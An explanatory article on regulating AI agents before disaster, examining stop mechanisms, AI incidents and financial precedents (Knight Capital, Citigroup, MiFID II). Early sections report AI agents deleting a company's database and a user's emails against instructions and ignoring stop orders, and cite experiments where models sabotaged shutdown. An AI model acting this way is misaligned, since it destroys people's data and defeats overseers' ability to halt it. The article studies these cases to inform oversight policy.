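# Regulation before disaster: whether AI rules can require control mechanisms ahead of a major failure

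## What it means to regulate before a failure

A reactive safety rule is a binding requirement that a government adopts because of a major failure, meaning an event with deaths or very large losses. An anticipatory rule is one it adopts before such a failure, based on argument, experiment or smaller mishaps. Governments now face this choice over AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or trading, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent can do damage faster than the person responsible for it can understand what is happening. A government could act before a major failure by requiring a way to stop such agents. It is much less clear whether lawmakers know enough to write that requirement, and whether the mechanism would work when needed.

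In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a US company that makes rental-management software. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account appears in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body. A block on deleting backups without a second person's approval might have helped. A stop button probably would not have, because nobody can notice a problem, understand it and reach for a button in nine seconds.

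Two months earlier, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, had more time to intervene when an AI agent acted without permission. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting messages. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue's orders to stop, sent by phone, had no effect, and that Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent. According to Yue's explanation in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost the instruction to ask first when it condensed its own working record to save space.

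### Control mechanisms

A control mechanism is any means of limiting, watching or stopping a system while it runs. The mechanisms available for an AI agent depend on how the agent is built. A language model by itself only produces text. When a user asks it to send an email, it writes a request, and a separate program, which holds the password to the mail account, sends the email. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting dangerous machinery, concludes that because this program is conventional software, revoking its password, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop the action whatever the model writes. Yue's messages went to the model, which could disregard them, but ending the process on the computer did not depend on how the model responded.

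Interruption means halting or slowing all or part of a running system. Withdrawing an agent's permission to delete files while leaving it able to read them is a partial interruption. Monitoring means observing a system closely enough to notice a failure in time to act. Noticing in time is most of the difficulty, and having an observer present does not ensure it. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The human "driver", whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone (Coglianese and Crum, 2025, *Leashes, not guardrails*).

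A kill switch stops a system on command. One example is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone nearby can press and which stops only that escalator. The term also covers proposals to let a government official shut down an AI model everywhere at once, so it means little unless one knows who controls the switch and what it stops. A pre-set limit automatically blocks or halts a system when it reaches a threshold fixed in advance, such as fifty deletions an hour for an agent that tidies files. Because it doesn't depend on a human reacting in time, it is well suited to failures that unfold in seconds, but someone has to guess the right threshold beforehand.

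### What a law can require

A law can require an operator to be able to stop a system, to stop it under stated conditions, or to obey a government order to stop it. Legislatures enact these requirements separately.

Under a South Korean provision dating from 2020, the head of any central government agency may require developers, providers and users of an "intelligent information service" to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and they must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. But the responsible minister may only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. As Perez reads the statute, the government can therefore order a company to use a mechanism that it was not required to have. Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, after a serious incident developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities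 may themselves demand a temporary suspension.

Such provisions are rare. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and corporate frameworks and found that seven contain a binding stop requirement of any kind. Only three of those apply to a system in operation. The others mostly apply to a service or to permission to use it.

In Perez's study of AI incidents, the requirement most often missing was clear authority to stop the system. Perez had two language models independently classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and kept 1,213. In about 80% of these, nothing stopped the system. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the means existed but nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to use them. The pattern was reversed for agents and other highly autonomous systems, where the technical capacity was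 missing in 30 cases and the authority in 5.

That suggests a law on agents should first require the capacity to stop. The evidence is thin, though. Only 6 of the 30 systems were software agents (most were vehicles and robots), and the breakdown was exploratory. The coders also agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it.

A law can regulate firms in one of three ways, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish by the stage of a firm's work at which the rule intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes a device or a step to follow. In 1893, for example, the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes. A performance-based rule prescribes a result and leaves the means open, as when a car must stop within a certain distance. A management-based rule requires the firm to analyse its own hazards,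 plan for them and follow the plan, without prescribing specific means or results.

The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 food-safety rules for meat and poultry plants show how the management style works. A plant charts every stage of production and lists what could go wrong at each. It identifies the points where it can control those hazards, sets its own limit for each point, and decides how often to check and what to do when a reading falls outside the limit. Inspectors may examine the plan and the records, but the plant does not need their approval in advance.

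A stop requirement for AI agents would look different in each style. A government could require a stop control of a specified design, or require that an agent reach a safe state within a set number of seconds of a command. It could also require each company to work out how its agents might fail, write down how it would stop them, and rehearse. A device is the easiest of these to inspect, but inspection helps only if the regulator has picked the right device. Results are hard to prescribe when the goal is to prevent a rare disaster, because a year without one proves very little. The regulator has to test a stand-in, such as stopping time. Coglianese and Lazer find that management-based rules, the third kind, work best where firms differ greatly and regulators struggle to measure outcomes. However, it can be unclear what counts as good management under such rules, and a firm can exploit that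 ambiguity.

### When a rule can come

A government can act at four stages: before there is any evidence of a failure mode (a specific way a system can go wrong), after laboratory evidence, after a near miss, or after a major failure. Each failure mode has its own stage, so a single technology, such as AI agents, can be at several stages at once.

Resistance to being switched off, for example, was a theoretical concern in 2016, when Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed mathematically that a system that learns by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them. A law passed then would have rested on argument alone. By 2025 there was laboratory evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models, even when explicitly instructed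 to allow the shutdown.

Experiments of this kind establish that a behaviour is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. Perez's review notes that the scenarios are artificial and that models often identify them as likely tests. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. Perez found two examples of such behaviour among the 1,213 real incidents, including a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. A legislator could reasonably wait for better data, but collecting it requires deploying the systems.

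A near miss is an event that shows a failure mode is real but does little or no damage. The incident with Yue's inbox easily fits this definition. PocketOS lost data and more than a day of business, but that is still far from what most people would call a catastrophe; the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act, for comparison, sets its threshold at 10 deaths or $100 million. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report on AI systems escaping human control, grades events on two scales: how many people an event harms and how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt. The second scale is useful here because a small accident that nobody could halt may be a more serious warning than a larger one that ended at once. The report also warns that without agreed definitions, people will raise false alarms over trivial events and miss the early signs of grave ones.

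The last stage, regulation after a disaster, is the familiar one. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. US regulators began to look for new ways to prevent chemical accidents, and in 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a management-based rule for plants that handle highly hazardous substances. The rule came eight years after the accident, so regulation can be slow even when it responds to a disaster.

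### Four dates

The date a government adopts a rule is a poor guide to whether anyone is safer. Four dates matter for any control: when someone foresaw the failure mode, when a rule required the control, when that requirement took effect, and when the control worked in practice.

The second and third dates can be years apart. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, which requires that people overseeing "high-risk" systems be able to halt them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the obligations for such systems have since been delayed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The fourth date may never arrive. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, suffered a ruinous software failure in 2012 even though a rule on trading controls was already in force.

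A required control can also be in place and working, yet fail because nobody uses it in time. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The escalator had a stop button with the legally required markings. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. He died ten days later. The button was about as simple as a stop mechanism can be, and anyone could see the hazard.

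Foresight needs the most caution of the four. After almost any disaster, one can find somebody who predicted it, but the same person may have predicted ten others that never happened. A forecast deserves weight if it described how the failure would happen and reached someone with the power to act.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge (1980) gave the standard statement of the difficulty, which he called the "dilemma of control", in *The social control of technology*. He argued that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is young and easy to change, and that by the time the harms are plain, the technology is so embedded in economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive.

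The second half of the dilemma is partly political. Companies, workers and customers build up around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it as it is. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that account but denies that the dilemma always prevents effective control, and it lists exceptions. Control has gone better where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emits known pollutants. It has also gone well in civil aviation and nuclear power, where the risks are complex but sit in relatively few facilities, run by competent organisations that can build in several layers of protection. It has gone worse where a technology is diffuse, expanding and hard to define.

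Some features of AI agents seem to favour regulating before a failure, and others don't. The PocketOS case fits fairly well with an old and well-understood hazard in computer security, a program with more access than its task requires. A system that models its own off switch and works around it is a new hazard. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which favours control, but anyone can install OpenClaw on a home computer.

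The best argument for waiting is that regulators know too little about AI, but this counts only against early prescriptive rules, not all early rules. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed prescriptions, and that developers know far more about their systems than officials do. They want management-based rules with continuing human oversight instead. A prescriptive rule written too early may lock in the wrong requirement. In their example, a ban on using race as a variable does not end discrimination if a model learns to discriminate from postcodes. A mandatory stop button could fail in a similar way, because an agent's work may be spread over several programs and cloud services, and halting one can leave the others running.

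The case for acting early is that some failures leave no time to legislate. Courts and agencies need a record of harm before they act, and Perez argues that a catastrophe could unfold too fast for them to build one. Fewer warnings could also mean that problems are harder to see, rather than that the danger has fallen, because a more capable system may be better at avoiding the misbehaviour that people would catch. Collingridge's own advice, which points towards acting early, was to stop trying to predict better and to prefer decisions that can be reversed. A working way to interrupt an agent is one way to keep the decision to deploy it reversible.

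The two cases differ most in how much a regulator must know. Requiring a stop mechanism takes less foresight than prohibiting a particular harm, since the same mechanism may work against failures that nobody predicted. But the regulator still has to know where an agent can be cut off, who will be able to do it, and whether stopping is safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut down in a fixed sequence. Halting an agent partway through a batch of payments could leave some payments made and others not.

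## Knight Capital in 2012: a control rule that already existed

On the morning of August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of some of its trading software. In 45 minutes the software made billions of dollars' worth of share trades that nobody had asked for, and getting out of those trades cost Knight more than $460 million. That is over four times the $100 million threshold in the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act, so it was a major failure by that standard. It is also a fairly close precedent for AI agents, because the software acted faster than its operators could work out what it was doing.

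The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010, and brokers had been obliged to comply since 2011. Two days after Knight's failure in 2012, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, pointed out that brokers already had to check that their trading systems worked properly. New rules did follow, and writers often present Knight as the disaster that taught regulators to require controls. A typical headline, from the week after the failure, is Treasury & Risk's *Knight Losses Spur Tighter Automated Trading Rules* (2012). *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities Exchanges* (2014), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, introduces a later regulation with Knight as its best-known example.

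### What the SEC foresaw

Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. In the years before 2010, brokers increasingly let fast-trading customers use the broker's identification code to send orders straight to an exchange. When nobody checked those orders before they arrived, the arrangement was known as "naked" or "unfiltered" access. Estimates of its share of US stock trading ran from 10% to 38%. Langton (2010), in *SEC bans 'unfiltered' access to markets*, reports that Schapiro compared unfiltered access to handing the car keys to a friend without a licence.

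The SEC proposed its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in January 2010. Its evidence at that point was a handful of small accidents, which it listed in the release adopting the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. In September 2008, many mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. A year later, the broker Southwest Securities reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a smaller firm that traded through it far exceeded its credit limit. In January 2010, shares in the chip company Rambus dropped about 35% on erroneous trades, which the exchanges then cancelled.

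The SEC extrapolated from these near misses to a larger failure. A trading algorithm could send 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20 each, and people took two minutes to notice, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC argued that checks applied before orders left the broker could prevent this.

The "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, came between the proposal and the final rule. The crash may well have made the rule easier to adopt, and the SEC cited it. But the rule still counts as anticipatory, because the SEC had proposed the ban on unfiltered access before the crash, as it noted that June, and the final version was substantially the same as the proposal.

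It is less clear that the SEC anticipated Knight in particular. At the meeting that adopted the rule, SEC Commissioner Casey described it as a response to the risks of customers trading under a broker's code (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010), whereas at Knight the broker's own software failed. However, the SEC had deliberately defined "market access" to include a broker's trading for itself and its ordinary business for customers, and it named computer malfunction among the risks. So it had foreseen this kind of failure, even if most of the argument at the time was about other risks.

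### What the rule required

A broker's controls had to block any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They also had to block orders that looked like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicated earlier ones. These checks had to happen before an order reached the exchange, and the broker had to control them itself instead of relying on a customer's assurances. At least once a year, the firm had to review whether the controls worked, and its chief executive had to certify that they complied with the rule.

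The rule mixes the styles of regulation that Coglianese and Lazer distinguish. The SEC prescribed certain kinds of control but let each firm choose its own thresholds and designs, as long as they were "reasonably designed" for the purpose. The specified controls were pre-set limits, and none of them was a kill switch.

Most of the rule took effect on July 14, 2011. Three industry groups had asked for more time to comply with the capital thresholds, because many brokers did not yet have such controls and building them was complicated. In a second release, also titled *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the SEC extended that deadline to November 30, 2011. The extension expired eight months before the failure at Knight, where this requirement would matter most.

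### The forty-five minutes

The fullest account of what happened is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the SEC's settlement with the firm on October 16, 2013. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The software was a router called SMARS. It took a customer's order, split it into smaller orders and sent these to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

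In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

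From about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half after the first email to find the fault, about twice as long as the failure lasted.

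When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it had no way of passing this on to the router, which went on sending. To fill 212 customer orders it sent millions of smaller ones and made over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each customer order. (When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, it gave the same figure as a count of orders. The settlement itself counts completed trades.)

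Knight's technology staff searched for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held the old Power Peg code, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. In 80 of them, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not intended to buy (a "long" position). In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back (a "short" position). Its trading had also moved prices. Wizzard Software's shares rose from $3.50 to above $14, according to Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*.

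Some controls elsewhere in the market did work. Circuit breakers that the exchanges had introduced after the flash crash paused trading in individual shares whose prices swung too far, as Schapiro noted in a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012). But a circuit breaker responds to a share's price and does not disconnect the firm that is moving it.

The SEC refused to reverse the mistaken trades, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda*, so Knight had to close out the resulting positions in the market. Five days after the failure, a group of Wall Street firms invested $400 million to keep Knight in business, as Knight Capital Group (2012) announced.

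### A monitor with no connection to the orders

When the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed a large position building up in the 33 Account, which held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected either that limit or its main risk monitor, a program called PMON, to the software that sent orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop orders from going out.

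PMON was a poor monitor even for someone watching it closely. It raised no automatic alarms and did not display the limits, so the viewer had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the 33 Account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

The missing connection was a breach of the market access rule, which required capital thresholds to block orders. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of roughly $148 million a minute. At that rate, the 33 Account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even if the positions had grown at a tenth of that rate at first, it would have taken about eight seconds. A sensible limit for the whole firm would have been much higher, but even a limit of, say, $1 billion would have stopped the router after about seven minutes,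 without anyone having to know what Power Peg was.

One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they lost too much, so the technology was within the firm's reach. The SEC also found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have shown that 212 orders had become millions. The firm also had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. It did cap the prices of orders, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

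The SEC's hypothetical example from 2010 was close to what happened at Knight. It assumed 1,000 orders a second, and Knight's router averaged nearly 1,500 completed trades a second. But the example wrongly assumed that people would take two minutes to detect the problem. Knight's staff detected it quickly and still took 45 minutes to stop it.

### What an earlier halt would have saved

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, reached a similar figure from the firm's first estimate. If losses had grown at a constant rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million and saved Knight roughly $409 million.

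But Knight's losses did not grow evenly. A firm that buys a share at the market price loses money only when it has to sell for less. Popper reported that most of Knight's losses apparently arose this way, because its own buying pushed prices up and it then had to sell the overpriced shares back. The loss therefore depended on how many shares Knight had accumulated and how far it had distorted their prices, both of which would have increased as the router kept running. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

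If the position grew steadily and the price distortion grew in proportion to it, the loss would have risen with the square of the time, reaching $460 million × (*t*/45)² after *t* minutes. Stopping at five minutes would have limited the loss to $460 million divided by 81, or less than $6 million.

That model is certainly too simple. The failed repair would have pushed more of the loss into the later minutes, while a burst of orders at the opening would have had the opposite effect. The SEC's figures are totals for the whole period, so they don't show which effect was larger. The $51 million is probably too high. Either way, a person with a switch could have prevented most of the loss, as could an automatic limit. Knight's staff had time to act, unlike in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but they had no instructions on when to shut the system down.

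### How Knight concluded that it complied

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls with its business and technology staff and decided that the controls complied. The review consisted largely of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or noticed that PMON could not block an order.

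Knight's written description of its controls left out important trading systems, one of which the firm added only in July 2012, a year late. The annual certification that the chief executive signed in March 2012 stated that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a drafting error and accepted that the chief executive had believed the firm was compliant. Eight senior employees who signed similar statements had also believed this.

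Knight had also had a near miss in October 2011, when it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems and one trading desk kept quoting prices based on the test data on the Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted the desk's quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. The SEC criticized Knight for making only changes that would "prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

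Knight was probably not an unusually careless firm. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 people and firms in the business. Among those interviewed, two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money and every exchange had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. Most trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies, because each check slows an order down. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges to catch errors. One firm had lost control of an algorithm twice, the second time because of a bug introduced while fixing the first problem.

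The SEC bears some responsibility too. The stock exchanges had brought a few cases under the rule, the first in December 2011, but the SEC had brought none before Knight. It had also issued no formal guidance on what the rule meant in practice, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million*. Its staff did not publish answers to common questions until April 2014, in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls*. Until then firms had to judge for themselves what "reasonably designed" required. The SEC's findings suggest that Knight misread its own systems, rather than exploiting this ambiguity as Coglianese and Lazer warn firms can.

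So the case is good evidence that a regulator can foresee this kind of failure. The SEC described it two and a half years ahead and required a control that would very likely have contained it. Only the last of the four dates came too late. The case suggests requiring firms to demonstrate that their controls work. If an examiner had asked Knight to run the router past a limit in a test and show that the orders stopped, the gap would have been obvious. It was not caught through reviews, written descriptions or signatures.

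Knight's failure alone cannot show that the rule as a whole was ineffective, because any similar losses the rule prevented at other brokers would not have been recorded. But errors did continue after Knight's. In August 2013, a programming error at Goldman Sachs sent wrongly priced orders to options exchanges and may have affected about 400,000 contracts, according to Business Insider's *Goldman Sachs' Massive Trading Error*, which likened the error to Knight's.

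### What followed

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the SEC's first under the market access rule, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was under 3% of what the failure had already cost. The threat of a larger fine probably would not have changed much, because Knight already had a strong financial reason to avoid the loss but did not know it was exposed.

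In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which sets standards for how operators design, test and monitor important market systems. A law firm's memo reposted by Mondaq lists Knight among the incidents that prompted it. But the regulation covers only about 44 organisations, mainly exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading venues, and the law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) stresses that it does not apply to brokers. The new rule that people most often trace to Knight therefore left out most brokers like Knight. The SEC later proposed extending it to certain brokers but withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025 (Mikkelson and Occhipinto, 2025, *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers*).

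The failure also led to a campaign for kill switches that would let an exchange cut off a single broker. At an SEC meeting in October 2012, a New York Stock Exchange executive suggested triggering the switch when a broker's trading volume passed a set threshold, according to Markets Media. *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the trade association SIFMA, records that participants liked the general idea but could not agree on how to carry it out. Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be best. The industry panellists wanted several layers of thresholds and a chance to explain themselves before anyone cut them off.

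Their main objection was that a sudden halt can spread the damage. Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, argued that an automatic switch could "destabilize" the market, and preferred that the exchange and the firm talk first. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012) also reports that when someone described whether a firm should stop processing orders as a "commercial" decision, Schapiro disagreed because the integrity of the whole market was at stake.

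Steinberg's worry is reasonable for a firm of Knight's size. Cutting off the whole firm would have removed about a tenth of US share trading without warning and left customers to find another broker in the middle of the day. But the SMARS router handled only around 1% of US trading, so disconnecting it alone would have stopped the faulty orders with far less disruption. To do that, an exchange would have needed a way to tell the faulty orders apart from the rest of Knight's business, which Knight's own staff had trouble doing.

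In September 2013, after a separate breakdown at the Nasdaq exchange, the SEC (2013) announced that the exchanges would propose rule changes to create kill switches. Two months later, the exchanges replied in FINRA's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC for Strengthening Critical Market Infrastructure* that the stock exchanges among them had spent a year looking for a common design and were still trying to agree on one.

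## Kill switches for trading algorithms: required in Europe, abandoned in the United States

In late 2013, while American stock exchanges were still looking for a common kill switch design, the European Union was finishing MiFID II, a financial markets directive that would require trading firms to build their own kill switches. The EU adopted the directive in 2014, and its detailed rules for algorithmic trading, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), took effect on January 3, 2018. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, proposed similar rules in 2015 and abandoned them in 2020.

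The Commission proposed the directive in October 2011, after the flash crash but before Knight Capital's failure. In a memorandum, the European Commission (2016) justified the detailed rules by citing the growth of trading technology and its potential risks. For Europe, the rule was probably anticipatory, though informed by an American accident.

### What Europe requires

A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at any trading venue. The EU regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm itself controls the switch, which cancels only its own orders. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so it can cancel some and leave the rest. Knight's staff struggled to do that in 2012. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, advised in July 2017 that the rule does not require firms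 to connect all their systems to a single button.

Cancelling pending orders does not undo completed trades or keep an algorithm from sending new orders. At Knight it would have done little unless someone had also shut off the router. Other articles of the regulation address this by requiring a firm to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and a written policy on when to use the kill function. The firm's compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can operate it. American brokers' main objection to kill switches was that a shutdown could itself disrupt the market, and the regulation makes the firm responsible for preventing this.

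Firms must also have pre-set limits that block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and that cap the number of messages they can send to an exchange. Another limit automatically switches the system off after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a certain number of times, and only a designated employee can turn it back on. This repeat limit would very likely have stopped Knight's router.

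Before using a new or substantially changed algorithm, a firm must test it away from live markets and get approval from someone designated by senior management. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest trading and message volumes of the previous six months. While the algorithm runs, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of an event.

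The regulation contains few other numbers. Firms set their own order limits and assess their own compliance each year, much as Knight did under the SEC's market access rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill switch as well. An exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and cannot cancel them itself, or if the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading.

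### Citigroup's error of May 2, 2022

The UK kept these rules after it left the EU, and a trading error tested them on May 2, 2022. A trader at Citigroup's London trading subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but entered an order to sell $444 billion worth. The fullest account is *Final Notice* (2024), in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's regulator of market conduct, explained why it was fining the firm.

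The trader had typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684. One field on the screen should have exposed the mistake by multiplying the units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was what the trader expected to see.

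A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft blocks", which a trader may override, and the trader overrode all of them at once without scrolling down. One soft block concerned the total value of the basket but could not display the figure because of the missing price data. The final confirmation box showed a total, which by then was $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

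Citigroup's automatic controls stopped most of the basket in stages:

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order as entered (349 shares) | – | – | $444 billion |
| "Hard blocks", which a trader cannot override | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |

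Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under fourteen minutes before the trader cancelled the rest of the order. The amount sold was 0.3% of what the trader had entered and 24 times what was intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The choice of algorithm also limited the damage. The trader had picked one that releases orders in small slices over the day. A faster one could have sold far more in the same fourteen minutes.

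### Why the rest got through

The main reason was that London had no hard block on the total value of a basket. According to the FCA, such a block would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm had not extended it to London. London's hard blocks applied to each share separately. The value limit was $2 billion per share, which Citigroup cut to $250 million three days after the error.

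A different control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by more than a set threshold. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The control suspended only 8 orders during the incident. A pre-set limit can therefore become largely ineffective even if nobody switches it off.

The monitoring was worse than the limits. The team that normally watched these orders had handed the work to another desk eight minutes before the error because staff were on leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about large orders and did not escalate them. As prices fell, it called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why, but did not at first suspect Citigroup's own orders.

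Another team was supposed to watch for signs of a disorderly market, but its software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem some twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The alert figures come from *Final Notice* (2024), a parallel decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

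The trader found the mistake at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, when a risk screen showed a large and growing negative position instead of the expected positive one. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and about three more minutes. Citigroup could stop its orders, as the rules require, but for most of the incident nobody knew it needed to. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million for weaknesses in its limits, testing and monitoring, but did not accuse it of lacking a kill function.

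The PRA had also repeatedly warned Citigroup about its poor trading controls from 2018 onwards. In May 2018 the firm bought 2 million shares for a client at the close of trading without making the matching sale, which pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. Its own review found that the monitoring screen did not rank alerts by size. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its internal reviewers found, but in 2022 it was still testing its systems one at a time. As at Knight, nobody had sent an implausibly large test order through the whole chain of systems to see where it would stop.

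By the $100 million yardstick this was a near miss, although Citigroup's loss excludes what other investors lost by selling during the dip. The kinds of limit that Europe requires clearly helped to contain the incident, but it is less clear how much the law contributed. A bank of Citigroup's size would probably have had many of these limits anyway, and the one that would have prevented the incident was in New York, outside the European rules.

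### Regulation AT

The belief that firms would build such controls voluntarily also helped defeat the American proposal. In 2013, after Knight's failure, the CFTC asked for comments on the risks of automated trading. In December 2015 it unanimously proposed Regulation AT (*Regulation Automated Trading*, 2015).

The proposal would have required limits on the price, size and frequency of orders, and a kill switch held by the trading firm. The switch would have had to disengage the firm's algorithms, cancel its pending orders and prevent new ones, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC proposes algorithmic trading regulations*. Europe's kill functionality covers only cancelling pending orders. Brokers and exchanges would also have needed their own controls, so each order would have passed through three sets of checks.

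Regulation AT would also have required many firms that traded only their own money to register with the CFTC. They would have had to keep a repository of the source code for the programs that decide what to trade, and let the agency inspect it without a subpoena.

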